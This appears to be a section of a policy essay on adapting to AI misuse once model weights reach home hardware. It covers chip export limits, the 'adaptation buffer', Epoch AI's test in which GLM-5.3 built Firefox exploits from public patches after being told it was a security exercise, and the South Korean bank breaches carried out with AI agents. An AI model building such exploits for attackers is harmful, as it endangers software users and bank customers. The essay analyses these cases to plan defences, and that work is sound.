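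China is also reducing its need for American chips. *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that systems using Alibaba's and Huawei's own chips can run Kimi K3, though Moonshot has not said which chips it used for training.

### What a limit on home hardware would have to cover

In October 2023, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip exports to China, and the new limits covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090. Nvidia responded by releasing a slightly slower version for Chinese buyers. The rule did not limit sales of consumer cards within the United States, and none of the options reported after Kimi K3 would have done so either.

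The 2023 rule would be a poor model for a limit on local AI because it was based on calculation speed, and memory usually matters more for one person running a model at home. The rule multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number the chip processed. The main threshold was 4,800, and the RTX 4090 scored about 5,300. The table compares that threshold with a hypothetical ban on graphics cards with 24 GB of memory or more.

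| Machine | What it can run | Over the 2023 threshold? | Covered by a 24 GB ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | Dense 27B model, up to 118 tokens/s | Yes | Yes |
| RTX 3090, 24 GB | Qwen4-35B-A3B, 127 tokens/s | No | Yes |
| RTX 3060, 12 GB | Qwen4-35B-A3B, 34 tokens/s | No | No |
| Laptop with 128 GB of shared memory | gpt-oss-120b, up to about 200 tokens/s | No | Only if shared memory counts |
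| Desktop with 32 GB of ordinary memory and no graphics card | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, up to 53 tokens/s | No | No |

To stop people from running a model like Qwen4-35B-A3B at home, a government would have to restrict 12 GB graphics cards and ordinary computers with 32 GB of memory. People buy roughly 250 million PCs in a normal year. If one in five has at least 32 GB, the limit would cover about 50 million new machines a year, and most of their buyers would want them for games, video editing or office work. The limit would also have to get stricter as better models fit into less memory.

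A ban on sales would also leave existing machines in use, much as high prices have during the memory shortage. Anyone who already had an RTX 3060 could download Qwen4 the day it came out.

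## Preparing for misuse that cannot be stopped at the model

Governments can delay the release of some weights, but they can't keep a capability off home computers forever. They can use the time before it arrives to reduce the harm it will do. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls this adaptation and defines it as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent. If ten million people can run a model that writes convincing scam emails, adaptation reduces how much money the scammers among them can steal, without changing how many people can run the model.

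### The capability lag as warning time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the cost of building a model with any fixed level of ability keeps falling. A rule meant to keep criminals from getting a model that can help a novice attack a power grid, for example, would have to cover more developers and more computers every year. Toner compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons needed less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

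Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle of assessing risks, assessing possible responses, and then carrying out the responses and measuring the results. Combined with Toner's emphasis on forecasting, this gives defenders four jobs:

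1. Spot the capability while only a few hosted models have it, mainly through developers' own tests.
2. Forecast when open-weight models will have it and when it will fit on home hardware.
3. Choose defences that can be ready by then. A browser maker can speed up its updates within months, but a power company can't replace all its old control systems that fast.
4. Check that the defences are in place, for example by measuring how many computers install an update within two days.

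Measuring resilience is easy to neglect. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes measuring a society's resilience by first defining the outcome that matters, then identifying what leads to it. For a bank, the share of its internet-facing systems tested this year is probably a better measure than its security budget.

To lengthen the buffer, Toner suggested that developers delay open versions of new capabilities and that researchers get better at predicting dangerous capabilities. Toner argued that the buffer had already begun for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of doing so.

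### A timeline for hacking ability

In cybersecurity, Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months, which sets the open-weight date. The time needed to shrink a model the size of GLM-5.2 is much less certain, at two to 17 months. The table applies these figures to a hypothetical capability that appears in January 2027. It also shows the actual dates for building complete exploits (programs or web pages that take advantage of software flaws) and adds the same shrinking times to those dates.

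| Stage | Hypothetical new capability | Building complete exploits |
|---|---|---|
| First hosted model | January 2027 | April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview |
| First open-weight model | July–August 2027 | August 2026, GLM-5.3 |
| 32 GB graphics card, fast estimate | September–October 2027 | October 2026 |
| 32 GB graphics card, slow estimate | December 2028–January 2029 | January 2028 |

The ability to build exploits spread faster than the average lag would predict. Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own, and finds that GLM-5.3 has similarly strong abilities. GLM-5.3's weights came out less than five months after Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee argue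 that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's estimate averages many tests, so this doesn't contradict it, but a defender worried about one particular ability should plan for a shorter lag.

The date that the fast estimate gave for a gaming card has already passed, so someone should test the newest small models for this ability now. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai has also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, with 320 billion parameters. At 4.5 bits per parameter it takes up 180 GB, which is far too much for a gaming card, but two 128 GB DGX Sparks, costing about $9,400 together, could hold it. In the personal blog post *a year to fix security*, jyn estimates that suitable hardware costs $5,000 to $15,000 and says the model needs almost no human help with attacks.

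Most attackers can rent an open-weight model as soon as a host offers it, so they don't have to wait until it fits on home hardware. Software makers should therefore prepare for the date the model's weights are released. The later date, when the model can run on home hardware, matters because after that there may be no host able to notice an attack.

### What GLM-5.3 did with published Firefox fixes

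When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study the new code to find the flaw it fixes. Users remain at risk until they install the update, a period called the patch gap. Mozilla develops its Firefox browser in public, so its fixes are visible before the new version ships. Cornelißen (2026), in *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits*, explains that Mozilla presents these fixes as ordinary improvements and leaves out details of the flaws. Mozilla also usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, according to its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*.

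In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether an open-weight model could see through this. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They gave GLM-5.3 the current version of Firefox, some simple tools and only the information public on the day that version came out. They told the model to look for fixes that had not yet reached users, then let it work alone for up to 48 hours. To succeed, it had to build a web page that copied a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking anything.

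GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. The researchers described the work to the model as a security exercise, and no hosting company's safeguards stopped them.

The $1,000 figure leaves out most of what the project cost. Epoch spent more than $100,000 on hosted tokens for the Firefox work, including early trials and building a realistic test environment. It spent about as much again on Google's Chrome browser without success. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions also needed a second flaw that wasn't yet public. Epoch reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so the next attack of this kind should be harder. Because Epoch used hosted services throughout, the study doesn't show that a model on a gaming card could do the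 same.

Closed models had shown the same skill earlier, so the result shouldn't have been a surprise. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had built working exploits from eight of 18 recent Firefox patches and eight of 21 patches for Windows. Windows source code is private, so keeping code secret offers only limited protection.

The benefit of faster updates is easy to estimate:

days at risk = days until the update is installed − days needed to build the exploit

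SecurityWeek reports that Mythos Preview finished all eight Windows exploits within 18 hours. An update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of an organisation's Windows computers, and a forced restart comes only on day 11. A computer that updates on day seven is at risk for just over six days, and one that waits until day 11 for just over ten. A better model that halved the 18 hours would add less than half a day to either period. Installing updates within two days would cut the first period by five days. These periods are upper limits, since turning an exploit into a real campaign takes further work.

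Ament and colleagues advise software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to move them from test versions to the main release faster. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, which may still be too slow when an attack takes less than two days to build. But installing every update immediately is also risky, because one could, for example, stop a hospital's scanners from working.

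### The breaches in South Korea

Breaches at South Korean financial companies began to come to light on 30 September 2026. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) calls them the first known case of AI agents hacking the financial sector. By mid-October the regulator had counted 16 affected companies and about 100,000 exposed personal records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Shinhan Bank reported about 25,000 affected customers, while KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 and Hana Bank 89 (Lee, 2026, *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*).

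The attacker used ARTEX, a free Chinese program that directs a language model to look for ways into computer systems. The security company CrowdStrike traced the attacker's servers and found that the attacker had left folders containing records of their AI sessions open to anyone. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and xAI's Grok 4.6 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program.

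**The main model was probably hosted.** CrowdStrike judged that the attacker likely reached DeepSeek through a company that resells access to models, according to Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026), which relays a BleepingComputer report. How the attacker reached GLM-5.3 and Grok is unknown. The breaches are therefore evidence of what a fairly unskilled person can do with a capable model, but not of misuse on home hardware. There is much less evidence of attackers running models locally. The South Korean security company Genians found signs that Kimsuky, a North Korean hacking group, had experimented with local models, but this doesn't show that the models helped.

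When Adam Meyers, who heads the CrowdStrike team, was asked what AI had enabled the attacker to do, he replied, "All of it." But he also thought the attacks succeeded because the systems had poor basic security (Moon, 2026, *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door*). Several companies lost data through side systems for employees or loan brokers, which Meyers suggests they may never have tested as carefully as their core banking systems. Regulators who reviewed 555 financial companies found security deficiencies at 130 of them.

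More warning might not have helped much. When the attacks came, financial authorities had been considering since June whether to relax rules on separating banks' networks from the internet, so that banks could use outside AI services to find their own weaknesses. The head of the Financial Services Commission admitted that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". Testing the loan brokers' system would not have required a new rule or a better forecast.

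### Checkpoints outside the model

Many crimes that start with the use of a model still require a later step where someone can stop them. That person doesn't need to know which model the criminal used or where it ran.

| Harm | Where someone can still stop it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in through a known software flaw | The owner installs the update | Old devices that no longer get updates |
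| Fraud by bank transfer | The bank questions or delays the payment | Victims who insist on paying |
| Making a dangerous virus | A DNA supplier checks the order and the customer | Suppliers that don't check |
| Networks of fake accounts | The platform notices accounts acting together | Private messages |
| Abusive images made and kept at home | Nowhere, until someone shares them or police search the computer | Most cases stay hidden |
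| Advice that deepens a user's own mental health crisis | Nowhere, unless another person notices | The user may be alone |

Software makers can fix more flaws in advance if they get a powerful model before attackers do. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, after receiving early access to Mythos Preview, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months. Anthropic's wider programme for trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Z.ai offered a much shorter head start, holding back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time for a couple of browser updates, but an organisation that is slow to update its Windows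 computers would barely finish one round.

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* concluded from this work that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed, provided defenders can get patches to users quickly. Epoch's study shows how important that condition is. GLM-5.3 broke into six versions of Firefox in a row, partly by reading the fixes, even though Firefox had one of the best head starts of any software. Early access also reaches only the organisations a developer selects, so a small savings bank, for example, has to wait for its suppliers to pass on the benefit.

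A design for a biological weapon is harmless until someone makes the organism, which leaves a chance to intervene. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous organisms and verify who is buying. These physical checks matter more for local models because, as the Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* notes, no provider can detect weapons-related misuse of them. Screening works only if nearly every supplier does it, since a customer refused by one company can try another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists DNA screening among its examples of resilience measures but calls such efforts "uneven and largely untested", though it describes some plans for responding to cyberattacks as relatively mature.

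Banks have an advantage over DNA suppliers because they already watch for crime every day. Someone with the stolen South Korean data could have a local model write a convincing script for a call from a fake loan adviser, including the customer's income and loan limit. Nobody outside would see the script, but the thief still needs the customer to send money, and the bank can question a large payment to a new account. South Korean authorities took a similar approach after the breaches, with a public warning and a month-long response described in Jun (2026), *Gov't issues consumer alert, launches monthlong effort to prevent fraud*. Better models can also help. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes systems that learn normal patterns of activity and flag phishing, card fraud and malicious DNA designs.

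Police can also still investigate when there is no provider to ask for logs, though their record against foreign hackers is poor. The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026) reports that 16 of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial companies since 2024 remain unsolved. Police expanded the team investigating the new breaches from 28 to 43 people (Jhoo, 2026, *Police expand financial hacking probe team to 43, add forensic specialists*). The best lead came from the attacker, who had carelessly asked for help writing a résumé for a security researcher, giving an age of 26, a city in southern China and a Telegram username. Even these details may be false, because the birth date the attacker first entered would have made them 19.

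The developer of ARTEX stopped publishing the program after the attacks (The Straits Times, *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack*, 2026), but existing copies still work.

For the harms at the bottom of the table, adaptation mostly means helping people afterwards. A platform can remove an abusive image once someone posts it, and a friend or doctor may notice a person in crisis, but neither can act while everything stays on one laptop. Losing a hosted model's filters matters most in these cases, because no later checkpoint can make up for the loss.

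### When the attacker has the advantage

Attackers may have the advantage in causing some harms, however much warning defenders get. A bank can survive a few successful frauds a day, but a single engineered pandemic could kill millions. If defenders stop 99% of attempts and there are 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. Supporters of strict nonproliferation conclude that the only safe course is to keep dangerous models away from everyone who might misuse them.

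Toner accepts that there are enough people willing to try an attack and that a single one could be catastrophic, but she disputes that permanent restriction is possible. Controls on nuclear weapons took an international agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that even those controls were only somewhat enforceable and relied on enriched uranium being a physical bottleneck. Inspectors would have nothing comparable to check for a 17 GB model file, which fits on a USB stick.

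Defenders can also prepare without knowing exactly what an attacker will do. Toner's examples include stockpiles of protective equipment, drugs that work against many viruses, and better monitoring for outbreaks. These would save lives in a natural pandemic too, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes.

This reply shows that restriction can't be the whole answer, but preparation may not be enough either. Toner concedes that the buffer may be too short or the necessary changes too hard, and says she doesn't like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. Even a few months of preparation can prevent a lot of damage from software flaws and fraud, but some defences against biological threats take years to build. A country that needs three years to expand its vaccine production can't wait until a hosted model shows the dangerous ability and then count on a six-month lag.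 It has to start based on a forecast, and each extra month that developers hold back such a model's weights helps it far more than it helps a browser maker that updates every week.
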